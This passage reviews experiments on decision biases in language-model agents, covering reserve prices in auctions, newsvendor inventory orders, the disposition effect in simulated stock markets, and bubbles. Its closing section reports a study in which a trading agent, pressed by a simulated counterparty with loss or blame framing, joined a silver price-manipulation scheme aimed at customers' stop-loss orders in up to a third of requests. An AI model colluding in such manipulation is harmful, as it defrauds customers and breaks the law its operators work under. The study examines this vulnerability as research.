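Each auction in Zhu and colleagues' experiment was a one-off, and each stay-or-leave prompt was self-contained. The results therefore cover a sequence of decisions, but not a long history in which an agent rereads its own earlier choices.

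Shah and colleagues ran a small test in which GPT-4o took part in 15 second-price auctions in a row and saw its past values, bids and profits, along with everyone's bids. Its average error was 12.8% of the average value in the first five auctions and 14.5% in the last five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The bias persisted, but the feedback was weak because a bad bid usually produces the same outcome as a good one. For example, if a bidder with a value of $30 bids $26 against two rivals who bid their random values, the underbid changes the result in only about 9% of auctions and costs about 18 cents per auction on average.

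Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, studied a longer series of auctions from the seller's side. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each played 40 sellers for 60 rounds. In every round, the seller set a reserve price (the lowest price it would accept) from 0 to 100, then faced one, four, seven or ten simulated buyers. If the item sold, the price was the higher of the reserve and the second-highest bid. The prompt included the results of all earlier rounds.

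Feng and colleagues told some agents that they were risk-averse and should choose lower-risk prices to ensure a profit. They told others that they were risk-seeking and should choose higher-risk prices in the hope of earning more. The risk-seeking instruction raised reserve prices, while the risk-averse instruction left them close to those of agents given neither. They found a similar response to instructions in an inventory task, and they conclude that the models are cautious by default.

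An instruction to take risks tells the agent to want something different, so it does not merely redescribe the same choice. Here it also nearly names the action, since a riskier reserve price is a higher one. The result shows that the models follow instructions about risk, but it is little evidence of whether they are prone to framing effects. Similar instructions had large effects on Zhu and colleagues' bidders, although neither risk aversion nor risk seeking is a reason to bid anything other than one's value. Telling the bidders to value a coin toss for $10 or nothing at only $4 lowered the mean deviation to −$4.71. When the figure was $6, Claude 3.5 Haiku overbid by $8.40 on average.

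For sellers, the default prices themselves may be a mistake. Feng and colleagues' instructions describe buyers whose limits average 25, and the chance that a limit is below v is (v/100)^(1/3). With one buyer, a reserve price r earns on average:

r × (1 − (r/100)^(1/3))

With one buyer, the seller's expected revenue is highest at a reserve of about 42, which earns 10.5 per round. The same reserve is best with more buyers. GPT-4o set an average reserve of about 2 with one buyer, which earns only about 1.5. Average reserves over all rounds were 16 for GPT-4o, 18 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 23 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 27 for the human sellers in the original experiment. Because these averages are all below 42, an instruction to take risks could move a model closer to the most profitable reserve by raising the one it sets. Low reserves reduce revenue less when many buyers compete, which helps explain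 why the models still earned slightly more than people overall.

Another condition is closer to a test of anchoring on past behavior. Feng and colleagues gave the models a record of a human seller's first 30 rounds and asked them to set prices for the other 30. They measured the distance between the models' prices and the seller's on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). The distance was 0.62 for models that had not seen the record and 0.31 for models told to copy the seller. It was 0.40 for models told to use the record as a reference but choose the most profitable prices, and it stayed at about 0.40 when the prompt also explained auction theory.

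The person's prices seem to have drawn the models' prices closer to them, even when the task was to maximise profit. However, the record also included buyers' bids, which carry useful information, and prices closer to the human average could be more profitable than the models' low defaults. The models also wrote all 30 prices in a single reply, without feedback between rounds, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would have faded as they saw their results.

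## Inventory decisions repeated with feedback

In the newsvendor problem, an agent must decide how many newspapers to buy before knowing the demand. Unsold papers are worthless by evening, and each customer who finds none left is a lost sale. As with a second-price auction, researchers can calculate the best answer. They can also easily repeat the task, with the agent learning the demand and its profit after each order.

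In the most common version, each unit costs 3 francs and sells for 12, leftovers are worth nothing, and demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 300. An extra unit earns 9 francs if it sells and loses 3 if it doesn't, so it is worth ordering as long as it has at least a 25% chance of selling. The usual way to write this is as a critical ratio:

(price − cost) / price = (12 − 3) / 12 = 0.75

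The best order is 225, the quantity that covers demand 75% of the time. If each unit costs 9 francs instead of 3, the best order is 75, which covers demand 25% of the time. Average demand is about 150 in both cases.

People tend to order too little in the first case and too much in the second. One explanation is that they anchor on average demand and don't move far enough from it. If μ is average demand and q* is the best order, the order q is:

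q = μ + (1 − α)(q* − μ)

The anchor factor α is 0 for an agent that orders the best quantity and 1 for an agent that orders average demand. If average demand is 150 and the best quantity is 225, an agent with α = 0.4 orders 150 + 0.6 × 75 = 195. Researchers calculate α from the order itself, not by comparing two anchors as the anchoring index does, so causes of a poor order other than anchoring also change α.

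Repeating the problem lets researchers test for errors that a single question can't reveal. One is demand chasing, which they can measure as the correlation between an order and the previous period's demand. Because each period's demand is independent of the last, a good agent's correlation should be about zero. Researchers can also test whether an agent's errors shrink with feedback by comparing later rounds with round 1, which is effectively a single question.

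### Orders that barely respond to cost

*Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B on this problem for 15 rounds at each cost, with ten different demand sequences. After the first round, the prompt included the previous order, the demand, the profit and a running total. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) used the same problem with 40 simulated participants per model, also for 15 rounds at each cost. Neither experiment used a reasoning model.

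The first three rows of the table are from Liu and colleagues, and the next six are from Zhang and colleagues. The row for people is from a laboratory experiment published in 2000.

| | Order at cost 3 | Order at cost 9 | Difference | α at cost 3 | α at cost 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 | 7 | 0.57 | 1.34 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 | 7 | 0.65 | 1.25 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 | −11 | 1.03 | 1.11 |
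| GPT-4 | 184 | 171 | 13 | 0.55 | 1.28 |
| Qwen-72B | 175 | 150 | 26 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| LLaMA-70B | 164 | 150 | 14 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-32B | 150 | 146 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| GPT-3.5 | 147 | 144 | 3 | 1.04 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o mini | 117 | 110 | 7 | 1.44 | 0.47 |
| People | 177 | 134 | 43 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Best order | 225 | 75 | 150 | 0 | 0 |

When the cost rises from 3 to 9, the best order falls by 150 units, from 225 to 75. People lowered their orders by 43 units, and no model lowered its orders by more than 26. The anchor factor obscures how little the models responded to cost. GPT-4o mini appears only half anchored at the higher cost, but it ordered between 110 and 117 units at either cost, which happens to be closer to 75 than to 225.

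An α above 1 means the order is on the opposite side of average demand from the best order, so insufficient adjustment from the average can't explain it. GPT-4 ordered about 175 units when the best order was 75. At that cost, ordering 175 units loses about 84 francs per round on average, while ordering 75 earns about 114.

GPT-4's orders also changed little with the shape of demand. At the lower cost, it ordered 182 units with uniform demand and 181 with bell-shaped demand, for which the best order is 184. Its order for bell-shaped demand looks almost perfect, probably because the best order was close to the number it usually gives.

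### Fifteen rounds of feedback

The errors mostly persisted. With uniform demand, GPT-4's average error grew by about 6 units from the first round to the last at the lower cost (0.41 per round) and by about 11 at the higher cost (0.77 per round). GPT-4o's error grew by about 4 units at the lower cost and 2 at the higher one. LLaMA-8B's grew by about 2 units at the lower cost and shrank by about 5 at the higher one. With bell-shaped demand, no model's error changed by more than 4 units. The only large improvement was at the lower cost with right-skewed demand, where GPT-4's error fell by about 27 units. Liu and colleagues give no margins of error for these trends.

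The models could hardly have learned much from the feedback at the lower cost. An order of 182 earns about 38 francs less per round than an order of 225, but the standard deviation of profit per round is about 725 francs. An agent would need hundreds of rounds to notice the difference from its profits alone. Feedback is more informative at the higher cost, where an agent that orders 175 units every time would lose money over 15 rounds about two times in three. GPT-4's errors grew at the higher cost too.

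Earlier rounds may also have affected GPT-4o's later orders. At the higher cost, its adjustment scores imply an average order of about 179 units when it had played the lower-cost rounds first and about 158 when it had not. This gap is consistent with a habit of large orders carrying over from the earlier rounds. GPT-4's orders differed by only about 7 units in the same comparison, and with ten demand sequences, either difference could be due to chance.

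Liu and colleagues describe a "paradox of intelligence", in which the more sophisticated GPT-4 does worse than GPT-4o because it overthinks. The comparison is weak evidence about whether capability makes biases worse, because the two models made similar errors without help and GPT-4o is the newer model. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models responded somewhat more to cost. Qwen-72B lowered its order by 26 units and Qwen-32B by 4, though both were far from the ideal 150.

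### Caution, arithmetic and guesswork

An order near average demand can have causes other than anchoring. Caution about risk favours smaller orders because they narrow the range of possible profits. Loss aversion also favours smaller orders. If each franc lost counts as much as 2.25 francs gained, the best order falls from 225 to about 209 at the lower cost and from 75 to about 44 at the higher cost. Either caution or loss aversion could explain part of the under-ordering at the lower cost, but neither can explain orders of 150 or more when the best order is 75. Caution therefore can't be distinguished from anchoring in an experiment that uses only the lower cost.

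Liu and colleagues tried to rule out risk by moving demand to between 901 and 1,200, which makes a loss impossible. Even in the worst case, an order of 1,200 at the higher cost with demand of 901, the agent earns 12 × 901 − 9 × 1,200 = 12 francs. They call this a risk-neutral setting, but profits still vary, so a cautious agent has a reason to order less.

The best orders in this setting were 1,125 and 975 units at the two costs. GPT-4 ordered 1,112 and 980, and GPT-4o ordered 1,126 and 976. Only LLaMA-8B still made large errors, ordering about 1,001 units at both costs. The biases nearly disappeared in the two GPT models, although the paper concludes that they persisted. The prompt also included the formula for the best order, so removing losses may not be the reason. GPT-4o followed the formula almost exactly with the original demand range too, which suggests that its main problem had been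 failing to set up the calculation.

Some orders came from mistakes. LLaMA-8B once used a ratio of 0.25 instead of 0.75 and multiplied it by average demand to get 37.6. In a round with the formula and the higher cost, GPT-4 wrote that the formula gave 225 and that it would order 210 to reduce the risk of a surplus. The best order was 75, and 225 was correct only for the lower cost, so the adjustment slightly improved a wrong answer, though Liu and colleagues present it as overanalysis.

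Random guessing can also look like anchoring. An agent that picks a random number from 1 to 300 orders about 150 on average, which gives an α of 1 at both costs. Zhang and colleagues found that the models' orders clustered on a few values, so pure guessing is unlikely. In many of their experiments, models also used uncertainty as a reason to repeat the same choice.

### Anchor factors and remedies in AIM-Bench

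*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 20 rounds of the newsvendor problem and on four other inventory tasks. In one of these, stock carries over between periods and delivery times are uncertain. The other three are the beer game (in which four firms pass orders up a supply chain), a two-level warehouse network, and a network with both a regular supplier and a faster, more expensive one.

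The last column of the table converts each anchor factor into an order in the 1-to-300 example.

| Model | Anchor factor | Equivalent order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | about 0 | 225 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.405 | 195 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.70 | 172 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.375 | 122 |

Qwen's factor is close to the 0.66 implied by the separate experiment at the same cost. However, these figures all come from the high-margin case, so caution could explain some of them. DeepSeek's factor is too high to be explained by anchoring on the average alone.

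Zhao and colleagues also told the models either to maximise profit or to minimise its shortfall from what perfect knowledge of demand would earn. The two goals are equivalent, but prospect theory suggests that people would take more risks under the second. The wording made little difference. Qwen's anchor factor was 0.70 with the profit wording and 0.74 with the shortfall wording, a difference of 3 units in the example. This is one of the few direct tests of framing in a repeated task, and the results showed no sign of the reversal seen in the disease problem.

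A prompt encouraging Qwen to think more slowly and reflectively lowered its anchor factor to 0.255 with the profit wording and 0.245 with the cost wording. In the example, this would raise its order from about 172 to 206. The prompt may have worked by getting the model to do the calculation. Reasoning did little to reduce anchoring in the single-question tests, but those questions had no formula for the right answer.

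The two studies had different results on demand chasing. Zhao and colleagues found much less of it in the models than in people. But Liu and colleagues found that after the largest forecasting errors, GPT-4o moved its order towards the latest demand 83% to 100% of the time, compared with 17% to 38% for people, who usually left their orders unchanged. This second measure counts only the direction of the change, so raising an order from 180 to 182 after demand of 290 counts as much as raising it to 280. AIM-Bench also gave agents a memory of several past rounds, while Liu and colleagues' prompt included only the latest one, which may have drawn attention to it.

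Doing well on the newsvendor problem did not carry over to the beer game. In that game, small changes in customer demand tend to cause larger and larger swings in orders further up the supply chain, a pattern called the bullwhip effect. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite had the largest swings of the five models. Giving agents information about their partners reduced the measured effect for Qwen from 13.8 to 4.5 in one comparison and from 23.1 to 10.7 in another. But in Zhang and colleagues' version of the game, sharing inventory information did not significantly reduce the variance of Qwen-72B's orders.

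*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found that agents in supply chains give too little weight to goods they have already ordered but not received, so they order again for the same shortage. This can explain these swings without anchoring.

### Why other agents ordered close to the optimum

Feng and colleagues added the newsvendor problem to their auction study and got a very different result. Over 30 rounds, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet placed tightly clustered orders near the optimum without any special instructions. The choice of model can't fully explain the difference, because all three conflicting studies tested GPT-4o. It ordered near the optimum in this study, about a third of the way from average demand to the optimum in the study by Liu and colleagues (176 units at the lower cost), and at or near average demand in AIM-Bench.

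The prompt printed by Feng and colleagues gives a new price and cost each round, asks for a whole number from 0 to 300, and includes no earlier orders or demand. The new figures may lead a model to recalculate each round, and without a history it has no previous order to repeat. It can also get almost exactly the best order by multiplying the critical ratio by 300. The prompt used by Liu and colleagues kept the cost fixed for 15 rounds and told the model to consider the costs of ordering too much and too little. "Balance" was a dominant word in the explanations, and a model trying to balance the two costs could easily settle near the middle.

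No experiment has changed these features one at a time, so this explanation is a guess. The reporting also differs. Feng and colleagues show the orders in charts but don't give the averages by profit margin needed to calculate an anchor factor. An average across margins can hide anchoring, because an agent that always orders 150 has an average error of zero over equal numbers of rounds with best orders of 225 and 75.

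Cautious instructions also lowered orders, and risk-seeking ones raised them. But as in the auctions, following such instructions isn't evidence of a framing effect.

### Newer models and a direct test

Supplying a calculation still helps newer models, though the gain is smaller. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tested models on 1,320 inventory problems. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.494 alone and 0.538 when it also received the recommendation of a standard inventory formula.

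A poor order can also follow a correct judgement. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks and explain every order in writing. The models identified 84% to 88% of hidden problems, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, usually within about a week. Yet two of the four ended with higher costs than a simple rule that used none of the warning signs. Those two ran out of stock least often in the weeks they had diagnosed correctly, and seem to have paid too much for protection. This kind of failure would not show up in an anchor factor calculated from orders alone.

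None of these experiments varied the anchor. A researcher could prefill the first order form with 50 or 250, chosen by coin toss, tell the agent about the coin toss, and let it change the number. The gap between the two groups' orders in round 1 would measure anchoring in a single question, and the gap in round 15 would show how much remained after feedback.

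## Purchase prices and losses in simulated trading

An agent that trades shares creates a new reference point every time it buys. If it paid $10 for a share that rose to $20 and then fell to $15, the share is now $5 above its purchase price and $5 below its peak. Tax aside, neither the purchase price nor the peak should affect the agent's next decision unless it helps to predict the future price. The agent should sell if the share is worth less than $15 to it.

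People tend to sell shares that have risen since purchase and keep those that have fallen, a pattern known as the disposition effect. In *Are Investors Reluctant to Realize Their Losses?*, Terrance Odean (1998) examined the trading records of individual investors and found that they consistently cashed in a higher proportion of their gains than of their losses.

The value function predicts the disposition effect mainly through its curvature, rather than through loss aversion. The curvature favours caution after a gain and gambling after a loss, as in the disease problem. The loss-aversion coefficient matters only when the next price change could move the share past its purchase price.

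### Twenty traders and a share worth 14

*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) tested fourteen language models from 2024 and 2025 for the disposition effect in markets where only language-model agents traded. In a single-model market, 20 copies of one model traded one stock for 20 periods, after three practice periods. Each agent started with 100 units of cash and 4 shares. Cash earned 5% interest per period, and each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability (0.7 on average). At the end, the experimenters bought back every share for 14.

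The value of a share is the average dividend divided by the interest rate:

0.7 / 0.05 = 14

A trader with 14 units of cash earned 0.7 in interest per period, the same as the average dividend on one share. Since the buyback price was also 14, a share was worth 14 throughout, and the agents' prompt included this fact. Each period, the agents read recent prices, their latest trades and the notes they had written to themselves. They then forecast future prices and submitted orders. A program set the price at the level where the most shares would change hands.

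Ouyang and Sui counted an agent as a seller in any period when its sell orders exceeded its buy orders. They counted it as having a gain when the previous period's price was above its average purchase price. For example, an agent that bought four shares at 14 and two more at 17 has an average purchase price of (4 × 14 + 2 × 17) / 6 = 15.

The table shows how much more likely agents with a gain were to be sellers.

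| What the regression accounts for | Increase in the chance of selling |
|---|---|
| Differences between agents | 5.0 percentage points |
| Differences between agents, rounds and simulations | 3.9 points |
| Differences between agents, and their price forecasts | 1.6 points |
| All of these | 3.3 points |

All four estimates are statistically significant, and each is based on more than 60,000 observations. In the last row's regression, an agent that forecast a return 10 percentage points higher was also about 6 points less likely to sell. Ouyang and Sui conclude that purchase prices influence the agents' trades independently of their forecasts.

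### When a gain means an inflated price

The shares that agents received at the start had no purchase price, so Ouyang and Sui set it at 14, which is also the shares' true value. Until an agent buys more shares, it therefore has a gain exactly when the stock is overpriced, which is when it should sell.

A hypothetical agent ignores the price it paid for its shares. It buys one share whenever the market price is below 14 and sells one whenever the market price is above 14.

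| Price | Average purchase price before trading | Does it have a gain? | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 14.0 | No | Buy |
| 13 | 13.6 | No | Buy |
| 15 | 13.5 | Yes | Sell |
| 16 | 13.5 | Yes | Sell |

This agent sells whenever it has a gain and never otherwise. This would look like an extreme disposition effect, but the agent is following the value stated in its prompt.

None of the four regressions controls for the gap between the price and 14. The adjustment for rounds removes what is typical of each round across all simulations, and the adjustment for simulations removes the average price level in each market. Neither removes the difference between a market where the price climbs from 13 to 18 and one where it stays flat.

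The forecasts capture part of the gap, because an agent that identifies the stock as overpriced should forecast a fall. When Ouyang and Sui added forecasts to the first regression, the effect of a gain dropped from 5.0 to 1.6 points. This implies that agents with a gain forecast returns roughly 3 percentage points lower than agents without one did. At least some of the apparent disposition effect therefore came from agents that forecast a fall in price.

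Overpricing could also hide a real disposition effect. The agents tended to forecast that recent price rises would continue, and those that did may have bought more as the price rose. The true effect of the purchase price could be larger or smaller than 3.3 points, or zero.

A better regression would compare agents in the same market and the same round. They all face the same price, so overpricing can't explain why those with a gain sell more. But agents with high purchase prices might still be the most optimistic ones, who bought during the boom. Researchers could avoid this problem by randomly telling half the agents that their first four shares had cost 10 each and the other half that they had cost 18, while giving both groups the same cash. Any difference in selling between the groups would then come from the purchase price, and measuring that difference in each round would show whether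 the effect fades.

There are other reasons for doubt. The printed prompt lists an agent's latest trades but not its average purchase price, so an agent could track that price over many rounds only through its notes. There is only one stock, so an agent never has to choose between selling a winner and selling a loser. Ouyang and Sui write that the effect persists across all fourteen models, but the published regression pools the models. In the DeepSeek V3 markets, the price almost never left 14, so those agents had hardly any gains or losses to react to.

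Ouyang and Sui also had a DeepSeek model score the agents' notes from 0 to 1 for signs of the disposition effect. When the price was above 14, the scores were 0.06 higher in one set of notes and 0.02 higher in the other. But the scoring instructions gave half marks for locking in profits, which is sensible at those prices.

### Whether the market corrects its traders

Individual errors might not matter much if other traders profit by correcting them. Ouyang and Sui measured mispricing as the average squared difference between the market price and 14. The "typical error" column shows the square root of that average, in units of price. In the mixed markets, 12 agents ran on one model and 12 on another.

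| Model | Squared error, single-model market | Typical error | Squared error, mixed markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.05 | 0.2 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.5 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.3 | 5.2 | 29.9 |
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 5.3 | 21.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 106.0 | 10.3 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 113.8 | 10.7 | 99.8 |

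Some markets priced the stock almost perfectly, while others were typically off by about three-quarters of its value. Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 are near opposite ends of the table, although they come from the same company and have the same number of parameters. Mixing models halved the squared error for GPT-4o mini but raised it for DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. Averaged over all fourteen models, the error fell only from about 25 to 20. Accurate traders sometimes pulled the price back towards 14, but sometimes less accurate traders pulled it away.

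A market can fail to correct errors because the traders' beliefs help to set the price. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, built a market in which six agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods. The asset pays an average dividend of 3 and the interest rate is 5%, so its value is 3 / 0.05 = 60. The price in each period depends on the agents' forecasts for the next one:

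price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

If everyone forecasts 100, the price is 98.1, so the forecast looks almost right even though the asset is worth 60. Each period of feedback removes only about 5% of the error, and the error grows if agents see a rising price and raise their forecasts.

In markets with six copies of one model, prices stayed at or very near 60 for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, while OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o3-mini produced a bubble in every run. Saxena and colleagues define a bubble as a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row. Qwen3-14B formed bubbles only with its reasoning switched on.

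They then put six different models in one market. Only two of the six had formed bubbles in single-model markets, but the mixed market had a bubble in about half of 50 runs, and the better forecasters joined in. When Saxena and colleagues placed a single Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini agent among five Qwen3-14B agents, it began by forecasting 60 and later switched to following the trend. This was reasonable because the experiment paid agents for predicting the market price, not for knowing the asset's value. Gemini earned more than GPT-5 Mini by anticipating the other agents' forecasts, but it made the price swings larger, while GPT-5 Mini made them smaller.

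These forecasters owned no shares, so their errors had nothing to do with purchase prices. But the results weaken the argument that competition will remove individual agents' biases.

Ouyang and Sui also changed the size of bubbles by adding instructions to every agent's prompt. The reported outcomes appear to be average prices, and the figure for markets without extra instructions is 16.96.

| Added instruction | Outcome when encouraging it | Outcome when discouraging it |
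|---|---|---|
| Following price momentum | 22.28 | 15.44 |
| Extrapolating past prices | 20.15 | 14.73 |
| Disposition effect | 15.22 | 16.45 |
| Loss aversion | 14.09 | 16.80 |

Encouraging loss aversion brought the outcome almost exactly to 14. Encouraging the disposition effect also seemed to help, though that difference could be due to chance. Both instructions give agents a reason to sell or hold back during a boom, which offsets buying by agents who expect the boom to continue. An accurate market price is therefore weak evidence that traders are unbiased, since two biases may be cancelling each other out.

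### Selling at a record high

A trader may also measure gains and losses against a past peak price. Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models*, using simulated traders that combined a language model with fixed rules. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, decided whether to buy or sell, and the rules set the price and size of the order. Up to five of these traders traded in a market with about a thousand others that followed only rules. The prompt showed each model-based trader its unrealized gain or loss, its past trades, and the highest and lowest prices so far.

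In one run, five hybrid traders placed 2,023 buy orders and 2,049 sell orders in total. But when the price was at a new high, 291 of their 393 orders (74%) were to sell. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that the record high acts as a reference point.

The prompt could also explain this result, because it instructed the model to keep its portfolio balanced and to sell if it held a lot of stock. A rising price increases stock's share of the portfolio, so a trader following these instructions would sell at record highs without any bias. Hashimoto and colleagues don't report how often the model sold when it had a gain compared with when it had a loss, which would be closer to Odean's measure.

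They ran a single-question version in which the model had bought 10 shares at $300 and had $30,000 in cash. They varied the current price and the record high or low, and ran 100 trials of each situation, asking for one order per trial.

| Situation | GPT-4o sells | Qwen2.5 7B sells |
|---|---|---|
| Gain, price at a new high | 97% | 86% |
| Gain, price below an earlier high | 85% | 87% |
| Loss, price above an earlier low | 13% | 20% |
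| Loss, price at a new low | 10% | 7% |

Balancing the portfolio can't easily explain these results, because the stock made up only about a tenth of the model's wealth. The difference between gains and losses is also far larger than the few points in Ouyang and Sui's markets. But a rule of buying low and selling high would produce the same pattern. The purchase price was also the stock's starting price, so whenever the model had a gain, the market had also risen. To separate the effect of the purchase price from such a rule, an experiment would have to show the model the same price history in every trial while varying its purchase date.

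The record high had a much smaller effect than the purchase price. It changed GPT-4o's selling rate by 12 percentage points and had almost no effect on Qwen. Llama sold in 84% of trials where the price was above the purchase price but below an earlier high, and in 26% of trials where it was below the purchase price and at a new low. It is unclear whether the bias persisted in Llama's long simulation, because the market results group orders by distance from the record high rather than by gain or loss.

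Hashimoto and colleagues also tried to reproduce a pattern seen in real markets, where returns tend to be lower after a stock nears its record high. The coefficient measuring this pattern for ten-day returns was −0.073 in real data, about zero in simulations with no hybrid traders, and −0.131 in simulations with five. Its standard deviation across the five runs with five hybrid traders was 0.190, so the simulations are weak evidence that the hybrid traders caused the pattern.

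### Loss aversion as an instruction

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, followed 32 agents through a simulated year of trading, repeating the experiment with GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5 72B. The agents traded five American stocks at their real 2024 prices, so their orders had no effect on the market. Each agent followed either a technical style, based on price trends, or a fundamental style, based on company accounts, and could switch every ten trading days.

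Li and colleagues gave half the agents a loss-averse personality, with prompt instructions to hold on to losing shares, give weight to the purchase price and postpone major switches after a loss. They instructed the other half to cut losses and treat purchase prices as irrelevant. The loss-averse agents scored higher on a measure of staying with a style after poor returns, with p-values from 0.0003 to 0.004 across the four models. For GPT-4o mini, a randomly chosen loss-averse agent would outscore a randomly chosen agent from the other group 84% of the time.

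The experiment tests whether the models followed opposing instructions over a year. As with the instructions to take risks in the auction and inventory studies, the results reveal little about what the models would do by default. In another run, Li and colleagues removed the personalities and randomly split the agents into two groups. The groups didn't differ (p = 0.41), but two random groups should have similar scores even if every agent in both is strongly loss-averse. A test for spontaneous loss aversion would compare how often the same agents switch after losses and after gains.

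Even as a test of obedience, the score is flawed, because it depends on how much an agent's returns fluctuate as well as on whether the agent switches style. The score is the average fall in return from the previous ten-day block, taken over every time the agent kept its style, with a rise counted as zero. An agent that never switched would score about 4 if its returns alternated between 6% and −2%, but about 1 if they alternated between 3% and 1%. An instruction to hold losing shares could therefore raise the score by changing an agent's daily trades, without affecting its willingness to switch.

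Li and colleagues also gave agents three other traits, including a tendency to follow the majority, but only two of the twelve tests of these traits were significant. Loss-related wording can influence a trading agent even without a personality prompt. In *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), an agent went along with 25% of a counterparty's loss-framed requests and 5% of neutral ones.

### Bets and exits after wins and losses

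In the slot-machine experiment with GPT-4.1, the "middle-income" persona, which started with $500, bet about $30 after at least two wins in a row and about $25 after losses. Dubedy interprets this as a hot-hand fallacy, the belief that a winning streak is likely to continue.

Betting a fixed share of the balance would produce the same figures. After two wins of $25 the persona has $550, and after two losses it has $450, so a 5.5% bet is $30.25 in the first case and $24.75 in the second. The persona also showed no sign of chasing losses, which the value function could predict for a player that still measures gains and losses from its starting balance. The "poor" persona's bets hardly changed after wins or losses, though its small balance left it less room to vary them.

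On one of the three machines, the model had a good reason to respond to losses. The chance of winning started at 40% and rose by 5 percentage points after each loss, up to 80%, so after three losses a bet was profitable on average. The model's fairness scores for this machine and for one with a fixed 35% chance of winning were nearly the same (55 and 54 out of 100). Bets settled within about five rounds for all the personas. The model adjusted its bets a little as its balance changed, but it seems to have learned little about how the machine worked.

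Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, examined 6,400 completed positions that agents took at live market prices in the summer of 2026, mostly in practice accounts. In 43% of these, the price moved at least 3% in the agent's favour within 24 hours, yet the agent closed about half of those positions at a loss. Selling winners too early can't directly explain these losses, but the figures don't measure the disposition effect, because they don't compare how readily the agents sold gains and losses. The agents also typically held a position for only about two hours, so some of the favourable price moves may have come after the sale.

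Barton and colleagues estimate that a fixed rule to sell after a 2% fall or a 4% rise would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points per position, though the agents would still have lost money on average. About 60% of the improvement came from avoiding forced sales of positions bought with borrowed money. Under the rule, the model doesn't decide when to sell, so neither a purchase price nor a recent loss can sway it at that point.

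## A trading assignment with framing sustained over many messages

The experiments on the disposition effect examined reference points that came from an agent's own purchase prices. A trading agent can also get its reference point from someone else's messages. In *A Push Down the Mountain*, published in November 2026, Harrison Margolin had an agent trade silver for Deutsche Bank while a trader at UBS tried to recruit it into a price-fixing scheme. The UBS trader framed the scheme the same way over months of simulated time, for example as a way to avoid losses. This let Margolin separate the effect of the latest message from the effect of the earlier conversation.

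The agent was Gemma 3 12B, part of a family of models with 1 to 27 billion parameters introduced in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). Each run, or episode, was about 40,000 tokens long and included 46 dated chats. On some days the agent could only chat, and on others it could also trade. UBS asked it six times between 7 January and 5 August 2011 to help push the silver price up or down.

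The aim was to trigger customers' stop-loss orders. A customer who places a sell stop instructs the bank to sell at the market price once that price falls to a set level. If two banks sell enough silver to push the price down to that level, they trigger the sale and can buy the customer's silver cheaply. Real traders attempted this. *In the Matter of UBS AG*, a 2018 order from the CFTC, the American futures regulator, quotes a UBS trader asking a trader at another bank on 7 January 2011 for help to "push silver down". Margolin built the simulation from transcripts in a private lawsuit, *London Silver Fixing Plaintiffs v. London Silver Fixing Defendants*, which Judge Valerie Caproni dismissed in 2023. The agent never mentioned the lawsuit in more than 120,000 replies, so it probably wasn't reciting the case.

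In the neutral condition, UBS simply made its requests. In the other four, it added one of these kinds of argument:

- Loss: acting alone will cost both banks money. "Separately, both sides get worse fills." (A fill is the price at which an order trades.)
- Gain: acting together will benefit both banks.
- Blame: the plan will fail because of the agent. "Without you behind me, the blade can't cut."
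- Credit: the plan will succeed because of the agent. "You sharing them is what lets both sides step right", UBS wrote about stop levels.

### How often the agent joined in

Margolin ran ten episodes with each wording, so each row of the table covers 60 requests. The agent "traded along" if it traded in the direction UBS had asked for. The last two columns show how often it agreed in its chat messages.

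| UBS's wording | Traded along | Agreed in words, same requests | Agreed in words, chat-only days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5% | 2% | 20% |
| Gain | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit | 18% | 8% | 28% |
| Loss | 25% | 33% | 80% |
| Blame | 33% | 12% | 69% |

Compared with neutral wording, the loss and blame wordings clearly increased trading along (p = 0.007 and p = 0.0003), and the gain wording did not (p = 0.52). But the framed messages include a sentence that the neutral ones lack, and that sentence gives the agent a reason to cooperate as well as a frame. Comparing loss with gain wording is the stricter test of framing, because both give the agent a reason to cooperate.

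On that test, the agent traded in line with 15 of 60 requests under the loss wording and 6 of 60 under the gain wording, a difference of 15 percentage points. It did so for 20 requests under the blame wording and 11 under the credit wording, also a 15-point difference. Each difference is only nine requests, and requests in the same episode are not independent. The agent also traded in line with more requests under the loss wording than the gain wording in three variations. The difference was 17 points when a second bank endorsed UBS's requests, 10 when the agent's own management used the same framing, and 3 when both happened.

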